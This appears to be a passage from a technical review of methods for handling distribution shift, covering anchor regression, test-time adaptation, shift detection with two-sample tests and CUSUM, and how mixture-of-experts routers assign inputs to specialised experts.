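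Most of that rise came from Alaska, where the contextual predictor's error was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the training states, so the contextual predictor had to extrapolate its coefficients. EACS can only choose or shrink coefficients it has already learned, which limited its error, but ignoring the environment would have made the error smaller still. Even without Alaska, the contextual predictor's average error would have been about 0.72. The 590 feature columns and the fixed summary give it more than 300,000 interaction terms, and it had only about 40 states to learn them from.

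Zuo and Wang reproduced both weaknesses in their simulated example by adding irrelevant features or reducing the size of the training shifts:

| Setting | EACS | Contextual predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Training shifts as large as test shifts, no irrelevant features | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| Five irrelevant features | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| Eight irrelevant features | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts up to half the largest test shift | 2.11 | 2.36 |

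### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise that needs no information about the new environment. Their method produces a single linear predictor and lets the developer choose how much protection it should have against shifts. If the environment label serves as the "anchor", the method minimises

E[(r − r̄ₑ)²] + γ E[r̄ₑ²],

where r is the prediction error and r̄ₑ is its average in environment e. The first term measures errors within environments, and the second measures differences between them. Setting γ to 1 gives least squares. A larger γ pushes the average error in every environment towards zero.

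In linear models, the objective equals the worst expected squared error over shifts in the same directions as those in the training data, but up to √γ times as large. With γ = 5, for example, the predictor minimises the worst error over shifts up to about 2.2 times as large as those seen in training.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden factor H that affects both a feature X and the outcome:

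X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise.

A is +1 in one training environment and −1 in the other. H and the noise terms each have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67 because X also carries information about H, and anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29. The table shows the expected squared errors when a fixed shift replaces A.

| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
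|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift in X, but it is the best of the three only when the shift exceeds about 3.5. It also protects only against shifts in X. In another example, where the shift affected the hidden factor, the causal coefficient did worse than the alternatives at every shift size.

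In practice, γ is hard to choose. In Zuo and Wang's experiments, cross-validation chose γ = 1 for the rental data, which is just least squares, and γ = 0.5 for the census data, which penalises differences between environments even less. Cross-validation selects for low average error in environments like the training ones, so it won't choose a γ that raises this error to protect against a larger shift. The developer has to decide how large a shift to guard against.

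### Training a model to adapt

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, train neural networks to adapt to a batch of unlabelled inputs. Each training step imitates the arrival of a new environment:

1. Choose a training environment and draw a batch of labelled examples from it.
2. Adapt the network using only the inputs in the batch.
3. Measure the adapted network's loss on the same batch, now using the labels, and update both the network and the adaptation procedure to reduce it.

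In one version, a second network converts each input into a list of numbers, and the main network receives the average of these lists as an extra input. Another version uses batch normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. This version calculates the mean and variance from a single environment's inputs, both in training and in use.

Handwriting is a good test case because the same shape can be a "2" in one person's writing and an "a" in another's, so no fixed predictor can classify it correctly for both. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, their model classified an ambiguous "a" as a "2" when it had two unlabelled images for adaptation, but classified it correctly when it had 50 from the same writer. The table gives accuracy for 35 writers who were not in the training data.

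| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst writer |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| Features trained to hide the writer's identity | 82.3% | 66.5% |
| Batch normalisation adapted only at test time | 81.1% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive risk minimisation with batch normalisation | 85.7% | 72.6% |

The last two rows suggest that adapting at test time is much more effective if training has prepared the network for it. However, Zhang and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected adaptation to help. They also note that the inputs don't help if their distribution is unrelated to how labels depend on them. Like the contextual predictor, the method has to learn that relation from the training environments.

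### Using stable features to label the data

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, found a way to use a spurious feature even if its association with the label reverses for the first time in the new environment. They first train a predictor on stable features alone. In the new environment, this predictor assigns provisional labels to the unlabelled inputs, and a second model learns from those labels how to use the spurious features.

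The provisional labels contain mistakes, but these are correctable if the stable and unstable features are independent given the true label. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and 1s that get the right provisional label Ŷ, and let X_U be the unstable features. Then

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Coloured MNIST meets this condition. Suppose the shape rule labels the images in the test environment, where only 10% of red images have a true label of 1. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so it gives label 1 to 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30% of the red images. The formula turns this into (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.50 = 10%, which is the correct figure. The system has discovered that red now indicates label 0 without seeing a single true label. (The published algorithm uses the stable predictor's probabilities instead of firm labels, but the correction works in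 the same way.)

The last step multiplies the odds from the two kinds of feature and divides by the overall odds of the label. If a red image's shape suggests label 1, the odds of that label are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with the same structure. The stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while the unstable one did so 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Test accuracy was 9.9% for ERM, 74.9% for IRM and 89.2% for the new method, close to the best possible 90%. On PACS, adaptation raised accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points, depending on which image style was held out of training. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, all the methods performed similarly once the researchers had tuned them properly.

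The method needs a stable, well-calibrated predictor to start from, and Eastwood and colleagues regard this requirement as perhaps the greatest obstacle to using it. The limit on unlabelled data also applies. In Zuo and Wang's example, extra noise in C₁ changes the distribution of Y given C₂, so C₂ would no longer be a stable feature. The method assumes that no such shift occurs, and unlabelled inputs aren't enough to check this assumption.

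### Choosing between the approaches

A single invariant predictor is the safest choice when inputs arrive one at a time from unfamiliar environments, or when different shifts could produce the same inputs. It is also suitable when the spurious association holds in every training environment, because a gate would have no examples of its failure to learn from. In each case, the stable features must predict reasonably well on their own, and a large error in one environment must matter more than a small loss of accuracy in most environments. If large shifts are unlikely and would do little harm, ordinary least squares or ERM may be the better fixed predictor.

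Choosing among fixed predictors requires a batch of unlabelled inputs and training environments that show when a feature helps and when it harms. It suits problems where most relationships are stable and only a few features are unreliable, especially if future shifts may be larger than past ones. The choice must also be accurate enough to beat always using the same predictor. Suppose 10% of environments have the noise variance of 9 from the proxy example, and the rest have a variance of 1. Always keeping X gives an average error of 1.70, and a perfect gate would reduce it to 1.55. If the gate chose wrongly in a quarter of environments of each kind, the error would return to 1.70.

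Full adaptation can achieve the lowest error when the best coefficients change between environments, as they seem to for bicycle rentals. It needs many training environments, relatively few quantities to adapt, and new environments within the range of the old ones. To avoid a repeat of the Alaska failure, a developer could check whether a new environment's summary falls within the training range and use a fixed predictor when it doesn't. Zuo and Wang suggest a related combination for future work, in which the contextual predictor becomes one of the gate's options.

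## How can a system tell at inference time which environment it is in?

The adaptive methods in the last section received each batch of inputs from a single environment. In ordinary use, inputs may arrive one at a time or mixed together, with no record of where they came from. A system may then have to recognise a known environment, detect an unknown one, or detect a change in a stream of inputs. None of these tasks requires the predictor's target labels, but each task needs different data.

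| Task | What the system needs | How many new inputs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a known environment | Past inputs, each marked with its environment | One if the environments barely overlap, otherwise a batch |
| Notice an unknown environment | Past inputs from familiar environments | One if the input is unusual in itself, otherwise a batch |
| Notice a change in a stream | Inputs in order, and a period known to be normal | A sequence |

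### Recognising a known environment

The most direct method is to train a classifier to predict the environment from the input. For a single input x, the classifier gives P(e | x), the probability of each environment e. If several inputs are known to share an environment, the system can combine them. It takes the initial odds of one environment against another and multiplies them by each input's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that input is in the first environment than in the second. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that this ratio is the classifier's odds times a known constant, which corrects for the number of training examples from each environment.

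Suppose a system has data from both the first training environment of Coloured MNIST and the reversed one. Colour and shape disagree in 35% of images in the first environment and 70% in the reversed one. If both environments are equally likely at first, one image in which colour and shape disagree raises the probability of the reversed environment to 67%. If they disagree in seven out of ten images from the same environment, the probability is 93%.

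The two original training environments are much harder to tell apart, because colour and shape disagree almost equally often in both. Reaching 95% confidence would typically take about 500 images. But the best rule is the same for both, so confusing them does no harm.

The second tool needs a model of the inputs in each environment, such as one language model trained on legal text and another on medical text. The system checks how well each model predicts the new text and applies Bayes' rule:

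P(e | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(e) × Πₜ pₑ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word), and pₑ is the probability that the model for environment e gives it. Suppose two environments are equally likely at the start, and the right model's log-likelihood is higher by an average of 0.1 nats per token. A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, so each token is about 1.1 times as probable under the right model. At that rate, the advantage totals 1 nat after 10 tokens, and the probability of the right environment is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. After 50 tokens the total is 5 nats and the probability is over 99%.

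These figures are for a text with exactly the average advantage, but individual texts vary. If both models are accurate and the total advantage is roughly Gaussian, its variance must be twice its mean. The total then favours the wrong environment in about 24% of texts after 10 tokens and 6% after 50. The advantage per token may also shrink as the text gets longer, because a medical model with a page of a contract in its context will predict the next clause better.

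The starting probabilities matter too. If only 1% of texts come from the right environment, an advantage of 5 nats raises its probability to just 60%.

Both tools divide all the probability among the environments on their list. If the list has two environments and a text comes from a third, both models may predict it badly. But if one does better by 0.1 nats per token, the system will be 99% confident in that model's environment after 50 tokens. It therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

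### Noticing an unknown environment

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual a single input is relative to a model's training data. A simple example is the highest probability the model gives to any class, which tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Other scores measure distance in the model's internal features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the average of each training class, allowing for how the features vary together, while nearest-neighbour scores measure how far it is from the closest training examples. Developers can use held-out familiar inputs to set the threshold for flagging an input as unusual, for example so that 5% of the familiar inputs are flagged.

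Scoring single inputs doesn't work when the new environment contains familiar inputs in different proportions. In Coloured MNIST, for example, no single image reveals that the environment is new. A two-sample test can detect such a shift by comparing a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones. One version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between distributions introduced earlier:

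1. Compute the MMD between the old and new batches.
2. Pool the two batches, shuffle them and split them into groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between these groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, and let b be the number of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If 20 of 999 shuffles reach the original value, the p-value is 0.021. When the two distributions are the same, shuffling does not change the data's distribution, so the test keeps its false-alarm rate at any sample size, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes. But shuffling takes computing time. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) proposes a version that is hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power.

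MMD also becomes less powerful when inputs have many dimensions, as images do. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) therefore compared ways of reducing the number of dimensions before testing. They applied noise, changes in class frequencies and other shifts to the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ran the tests on between 10 and 10,000 new images. The best approach overall was to run the images through an existing label classifier and test whether the distribution of its outputs had changed.

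Detecting a shift from a model's outputs can fail badly if the model relies on a spurious feature. A classifier that uses only colour in Coloured MNIST gives each label to half of the images in every environment, so the distribution of its outputs stays the same even when its accuracy falls from 85% to 10%. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can disappear when the inputs are reduced to fewer dimensions, but they expect this to be very rare unless someone causes it deliberately.

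Another test trains a new classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the steps:

1. Mark the old inputs 0 and an equal number of new inputs 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the mark.
4. Measure its accuracy on the inputs set aside.
5. Check whether this accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

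If nothing has changed, no classifier can do better than 50% on average. With n inputs set aside, the standard deviation of its accuracy is 1/(2√n), which is 2.5 percentage points for 400 inputs. At the 5% level, the test therefore reports a shift if accuracy exceeds about 54%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability of detecting the shift is about

Φ[(ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)],

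where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.64 for a 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 55% detects the shift 64% of the time with 400 inputs set aside, and 94% of the time with 1,000.

In Coloured MNIST, the best classifier for telling the first training environment from the one where the colour correlation is reversed would mark an image as new when its colour and shape disagree. It would be right on 67.5% of images from the two environments, so 100 held-out images would be enough to detect the shift about 98% of the time.

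Lopez-Paz and Oquab also tried the test on articles from a machine learning conference. It distinguished all five pairs of subject categories every time, while the standard MMD test succeeded 88% to 100% of the time. However, inputs used to train the classifier can't also be used in the test, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets.

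### Noticing that a stream has changed

Sequential change detection accumulates weak evidence from hour to hour. A separate two-sample test each hour would not use evidence from earlier hours, and at the 5% level, the tests would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of normal days.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let zₜ be the out-of-distribution score of input t, minus the average score in a normal period and divided by the standard deviation in that period. The system updates

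Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes S drift back towards zero in normal conditions, and the maximum prevents a long quiet period from cancelling out a later change.

Suppose k = 0.5, h = 5 and the scores are independent and Gaussian. If the average score rises by one standard deviation, S grows by about 0.5 per input, and the alarm comes after about 10 inputs. Without a change, a false alarm occurs about once every 940 inputs. Lowering h to 4 triggers the alarm two inputs sooner but causes a false alarm about once every 340 inputs.

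In *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, Park and Park (2025) replace the fixed limit with a p-value. They add up the standardised values, divide the sum by the square root of the number of values, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. They apply this test during training to the size of the updates an expert receives, as one of two signs that the model needs another expert. If the test is used on a stream of inputs, the mean should come from an earlier period, because deviations from a series' own mean always add up to zero.

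### Using a language model's router as the detector

Some systems already have a component that could detect a change in environment. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. If the router gives many experts similar scores, the input may be unlike the training data.

In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) tested this idea on Granite-MoE, a model with 40 experts in each routing layer. They fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and froze it. They then trained small networks in the ten most sensitive layers to predict a Gaussian distribution for the experts' scores instead of a fixed score for each expert. The sum of the variances measures the router's uncertainty. A second version learns a temperature, which controls how evenly the router spreads probability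 among the experts.

The researchers checked whether each measure could distinguish OpenBookQA questions from four unfamiliar sets. Like OpenBookQA, ARC contains school science questions, while MedMCQA covers medicine and MMLU-Law covers law. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a random unfamiliar question scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

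| Measure of uncertainty | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA | MMLU-Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the ordinary router's probabilities | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 | 0.652 |
| Variance of scores when parts of the router are randomly switched off | 0.610 | 0.677 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.717 |
| Learned variance of scores | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 | 0.749 |
| Entropy with a learned temperature | 0.621 | 0.693 | 0.834 | 0.824 | 0.743 |

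The learned variance helped most with medicine and law but was no better than the ordinary router's entropy on ARC-Easy. The pattern was similar on Qwen-MoE, where the average rose from 0.677 to 0.773, and on DeepSeek-MoE, where it rose from 0.637 to 0.733. The extra computation was only about 1%. However, the comparison includes only measures taken from the router, so it doesn't show that these measures are better than a score based on the model's answers.

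Even an AUROC of 0.834 is modest for decisions about single questions. If both groups' scores are Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar questions catches about 39% of the law questions and 10% of the ARC-Easy ones. Averaging the score over ten independent questions from the same source would raise these figures to over 99% for law and about 34% for ARC-Easy.

### Using the uncertainty of time-series encoders

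*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty to choose among 17 encoders, networks that turn a stretch of a time series into a list of numbers. Each encoder was trained on one of four sources: sound recordings, human motion, torque measurements or transformer temperatures. The encoders are Bayesian, meaning each has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values.

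For a new dataset, the system takes 192 unlabelled windows of 96 observations and runs each encoder on them with 40 random draws of its weights. It measures how much the encoder's output varies between draws and divides this by the variation on the encoder's own source data. A low ratio is supposed to mean that the new data resemble the source data. The system selects the encoders with the lowest ratios and, among these, gives more weight to those with lower ratios.

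To check the ratio, the researchers compared it with a distance based on eight summary statistics, including the mean, percentiles and correlations over time. Across eight datasets, the rank correlation between the two was 0.93 for a torque encoder, 0.81 for a sound encoder and 0.91 for a temperature encoder. The individual ratios were less reassuring:

| New data | Torque encoder: distance | Torque encoder: ratio | Sound encoder: distance | Sound encoder: ratio |
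|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| Weather | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Torque, second operating condition | 4.0 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Torque, third operating condition | 30.8 | 143.8 | 30.5 | 3.0 |
| Electricity consumption | 419.6 | 1,878 | 419.8 | 2.8 |

Both encoders' outputs varied less on human motion than on their own source data, so a rule that flagged ratios above 1 would have missed the human motion data. The sound encoder's ratio also stopped rising at about 3, however distant the data were. Toure and colleagues prove that a ratio below 1 is possible even when the new inputs don't overlap with the old ones.

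The selected encoders then forecast seven new datasets, with final forecasting layers trained on labelled data from each. Choosing three encoders by uncertainty gave a mean squared error of 0.398, compared with 0.406 by distance. Choosing by uncertainty improved the reliability of the forecast ranges more. Ranges meant to contain 90% of the true values contained 89.0%, compared with 82.3% for the distance method.

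The uncertainty ranking was less useful for choosing among the better candidates:

| Four encoders used | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| The four with the lowest ratios | 0.390 |
| A random four of the eight lowest | 0.379 |
| The highest four of the eight lowest | 0.379 |
| The four with the highest ratios overall | 0.404 |
| A random four of all 17 | 0.509 |

The shortlist of eight was useful, but the order within it didn't help. Oddly, the four least familiar encoders did much better than a random four. This may be partly because the selections were weighted differently.

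### Why detection does not reveal harm

All of these tools examine only the inputs, but harm depends on how the inputs relate to the label. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows this with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data. Reassigning the labels without changing the inputs made accuracy collapse, but the detector did no better than it had with no shift. Changing the label frequencies also changed the inputs, and the detector picked up the change if it was substantial. Zuo and Wang's proof implies that a better detector can't solve this problem using unlabelled inputs alone.

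The opposite error, flagging a harmless shift, is also common. Input distributions change constantly, and Rabanser and colleagues note that many of these changes do no harm. With enough data, a two-sample test will detect them anyway.

The cause of a shift can also matter. If the recorded incomes of a bank's customers suddenly double, the customers may have become richer, or a program may have started recording incomes in a different currency. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing both kinds of change on older data with known labels, then measuring the effect on the model. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally gave better estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

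A few new labels are often enough to identify the environment. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the original model's accuracy on them. In Coloured MNIST, these would be images in which colour and shape disagree. The colour rule is right on 57% of such images in the first training environment but only 4% in the reversed one, so a dozen labels would probably be enough to distinguish the two. In general, accuracy on the most unusual inputs may understate overall accuracy in the new environment.

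If some true labels keep arriving, the system can monitor its error directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements these labels with ones predicted by a larger network. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the model's error passed the safe limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm about 160 steps later, compared with about 200 for a monitor without the predicted labels.

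### What false alarms cost

The significance level of a test limits how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but not what share of its alarms are false. Suppose a system runs one test a day at the 5% level, a harmful shift is present on 1% of days, and the test detects it 90% of the time. In a year, the test will raise about 18 false alarms and three real ones, so only 15% of alarms are real.

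Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what happens after each alarm. If doctors must label several hundred scans each time, they may soon start to ignore the alarms. If the system switches to an invariant predictor for the day, the only harm from a false alarm is some lost accuracy. In Coloured MNIST, the shape rule is the better choice whenever the probability of the reversed environment is above about 13%. When 15% of alarms are real, the system should therefore switch at every alarm, even though most are false.

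## How do routers assign inputs to specialised submodels?

A system that can tell environments apart still needs a rule for choosing a submodel. The rule can be a simple threshold, like the one just given for Coloured MNIST. More often, the router is a small network that learns from data which submodel to choose, without being given environment labels.

### The original mixture of experts

When one network learns several different subtasks, correcting an error on one can damage what it has learned about another. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed using several small networks instead, with a gating network that sets how much each one counts for a given input.

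The gate gives each expert i a score hᵢ, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).

Suppose three experts have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The combined output is the weighted average Σ pᵢoᵢ, where pᵢ is the weight of expert i and oᵢ is its output. If the experts predict 10, 20 and 60, the system predicts about 17.

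Whether the experts specialise depends on the training loss. The obvious choice is the squared error of the combined output, ‖d − Σ pᵢoᵢ‖², where d is the correct answer and pᵢ and oᵢ are the weight and output of expert i. With this loss, the experts' errors can cancel out. If the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted experts predict 4 and 16, the loss is zero, although each expert is off by 6. Jacobs and colleagues found that this loss tends to produce systems that use many experts for every input.

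They therefore considered the loss Σ pᵢ‖d − oᵢ‖², which is 36 in the same example. Each expert now has to produce the whole answer. The gate gives more weight to experts whose error is below the weighted average and less to the others.

A third loss worked better still:

−log Σ pᵢ exp(−½‖d − oᵢ‖²).

The third loss has an advantage over the second because it changes which expert learns fastest. Suppose two experts have equal weights and miss the correct answer by 2 and 3. Under the second loss, the push on each expert is proportional to its weight times its error, so the worse expert changes faster. The third loss replaces the weight with the expert's share of the sum inside the logarithm, which is 0.92 for the better expert and 0.08 for the worse one. Multiplying these shares by the errors gives pushes of 1.85 and 0.23. The better expert therefore learns more from the example, so a small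 early advantage can grow into a specialism.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 people, using two acoustic measurements of each recording. The vowels formed two pairs that were easy to confuse. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary, and different experts learned to separate different pairs. The mixtures classified 90% of the test data correctly, the same as ordinary networks of similar size, but reached the target training error in about half as many passes through the data. The mixtures had four or eight experts, but only two or three had noticeable weight at the end of each run.

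### Running only a few experts

In the original design, every expert processes every input, so adding experts makes the system slower. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, kept only the k highest scores and applied the softmax to those. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and k = 2, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the third expert doesn't run. In the earlier example, the prediction falls from about 17 to 12.7 because the third expert, which predicted 60, no longer contributes.

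Shazeer and colleagues put a layer of such experts inside a language model and routed each position in the text separately. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that come next. A model with 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, had 24% lower perplexity than a model that used roughly the same computation without this extra capacity. Large language models now often use this design, called a sparse mixture of experts. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6% of the experts in a layer for each token (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

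Shazeer and colleagues also added random noise to the scores before choosing the experts. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) describes this noise as a common way to make the router explore different experts and to stabilise training.

The number of active experts can also vary. Park and Park use top-p routing, which runs the smallest set of experts whose weights add up to at least p. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, a threshold of 0.6 selects one expert and a threshold of 0.8 selects two. The router therefore uses more experts when the weights are spread more evenly. Early in training, their method also copies an expert if the test of update sizes described earlier raises an alarm and the updates are almost perpendicular to the expert's existing weights. The original and the copy then train separately, and the method later removes the copy if the model does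 just as well without it.

### Why balancing can prevent specialisation

Without a correction, a router tends to give the same few experts large weights. Those experts get more training, so they improve faster and the router selects them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues countered this by penalising differences in the total weight each expert receives. They added a second penalty because experts with equal total weights can still have very unequal workloads, for example when one gets a few inputs with large weights and another gets many with small ones.

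A common version for N experts is the load-balancing loss

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four experts and a perfectly even load, L = 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with full confidence, L = 4.

The loss can discourage specialisation by environment, depending on which tokens it is averaged over. Suppose a router sends all computer code to one expert and all fiction to another. In a batch with equal amounts of each, each expert processes half of the tokens and the loss has its minimum value of 1. But if the system computes the loss separately for a batch of code and a batch of fiction, the loss is 2 for each batch, the worst possible value for two experts. The router can lower the loss on the code batch only by sending some of the code to the fiction expert.

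Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most training software did this. It calculated the loss on the few texts that one processor handled at a time, which often came from a single domain. They instead shared the counts between processors, so that the load had to be even only across a much larger and more varied batch. This table gives their results on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school maths), and the perplexity on text not used in training.

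| Model size | Texts per balancing batch | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.17 |
| 3.4 billion parameters | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.04 |
| 15 billion parameters | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.78 |
| 15 billion parameters | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.60 |
| 43 billion parameters | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.86 |
| 43 billion parameters | 128 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.78 |

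The experts also became more specialised. With small batches, the router used most experts about equally often for literature, and no expert's selection rate exceeded 15% on code or maths. With large batches, many experts had rates above 20% on maths.

A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the loss on a small random sample of tokens from the large batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and better than with the usual small batches (8.167), so the variety of the text mattered more than the amount.

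Some developers drop the balancing loss and adjust the experts' scores directly, raising the scores of experts that have received too few inputs. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that such a method can balance the overall load almost perfectly. Qiu and colleagues found that this method also worked better when it counted the load over large batches, which lowered perplexity from 8.52 to 8.08.

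Balancing the load across experts limits specialisation even when it is done over the whole training set. If 64 experts must process equal shares of the text, each processes about 1.6% of it. An environment that supplies only 0.1% of the text therefore can't have an expert to itself, however different it is.

### What experts inside language models specialise in

Herbst and colleagues looked for specialised roles, such as law or medicine, among the experts in a language model. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages where it had the strongest effect and asked a language model to describe what the expert did. They then checked whether the describing model could use that description to distinguish new passages where the expert was active from passages where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum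 of 1.

Some experts did specialise in a subject. One handled mostly patents and legal documents, and another handled the provinces and districts of Iran. Others performed grammatical or mechanical tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX or completing chemical names from fragments. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are best understood as specialists in narrow tasks.

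They support this by measuring how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. Late in the network, the difference was much larger with the vocabulary divided into 5,000 groups than into 10. Part of this increase is automatic, because splitting groups can raise the measured difference but never lower it. The low scores for broad groups are better evidence that experts don't specialise in broad subjects.

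The descriptions may also seem neat because they were based on the passages where each expert was most active. *RouterInterp* (2026) examined which features of a token predict whether the router will choose a given expert. In the deepest layer tested, each expert's features fell into about 11 separate clusters, both in OLMoE and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The mix of experts also changed little between sources of text.

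*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) explains routing in terms of the model's internal representations. The router is a linear function, so it sends tokens with similar representations to similar experts, whether or not people would consider the tokens' subjects related. The paper also reports that the experts chosen for a prompt don't predict those chosen for the model's answer. In deeper layers, unrelated inputs can activate almost the same experts, especially in reasoning models.

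In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these findings by looking at the individual neurons inside experts. They measured how much each neuron contributed to a layer's output, taking into account the weight the router gave its expert, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%.

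The specialised neurons were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. For each kind of text, 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that kind alone, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. Their share of the tokens from that kind of text was also 4 to 26 percentage points higher than their share of tokens from other kinds, depending on the model. A subject can therefore influence routing even if no expert serves only that subject.

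The format of a task also affects which neurons are important. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended text on the same subject or in the same language, the important neurons overlapped by only 35% on average, versus 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. A token-level router may therefore be unreliable for applications that need to know which hospital or website their inputs come from. This is consistent with Li and Wicker's modest success in using such a router to recognise unfamiliar questions.

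### Giving each expert its own data

Developers who want experts for particular environments can divide the training data themselves. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the feed-forward network in each layer of a language model with eight experts, one for each domain, such as legal text, medical papers and product reviews. During training, each document's domain label determined which expert processed it, while all documents shared the rest of the network.

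When the source of a new document is unknown, DEMix uses Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, to estimate the probability of each domain from the text so far. It then weights the experts' predictions by these probabilities. DEMix had lower perplexity than comparable ordinary models. Developers could also add an expert for a new domain, or remove one to stop the model from using unwanted data, without retraining the others.

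*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) separates the experts completely:

1. Train one language model on a mixture of data.
2. Make a copy for each domain, and train each copy on that domain alone.
3. Combine the copies' predictions with weights estimated from the text, or average their parameters to get a single model.

The copies don't need to communicate during training, so they can run on separate computers. In the largest experiment, experts for 64 domains performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much computation. Ensembles trained on random splits did poorly, so the benefit depended on dividing the data by domain.

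Many collections of text have no domain labels, so in the clustered version, c-BTM, Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023) group documents by the words they contain and train an expert on each group. The router measures how close a new text is to the centre of each group and runs the experts for the nearest groups. The method outperformed single models given the same amount of training data, and again meaningful groups worked better than random ones.

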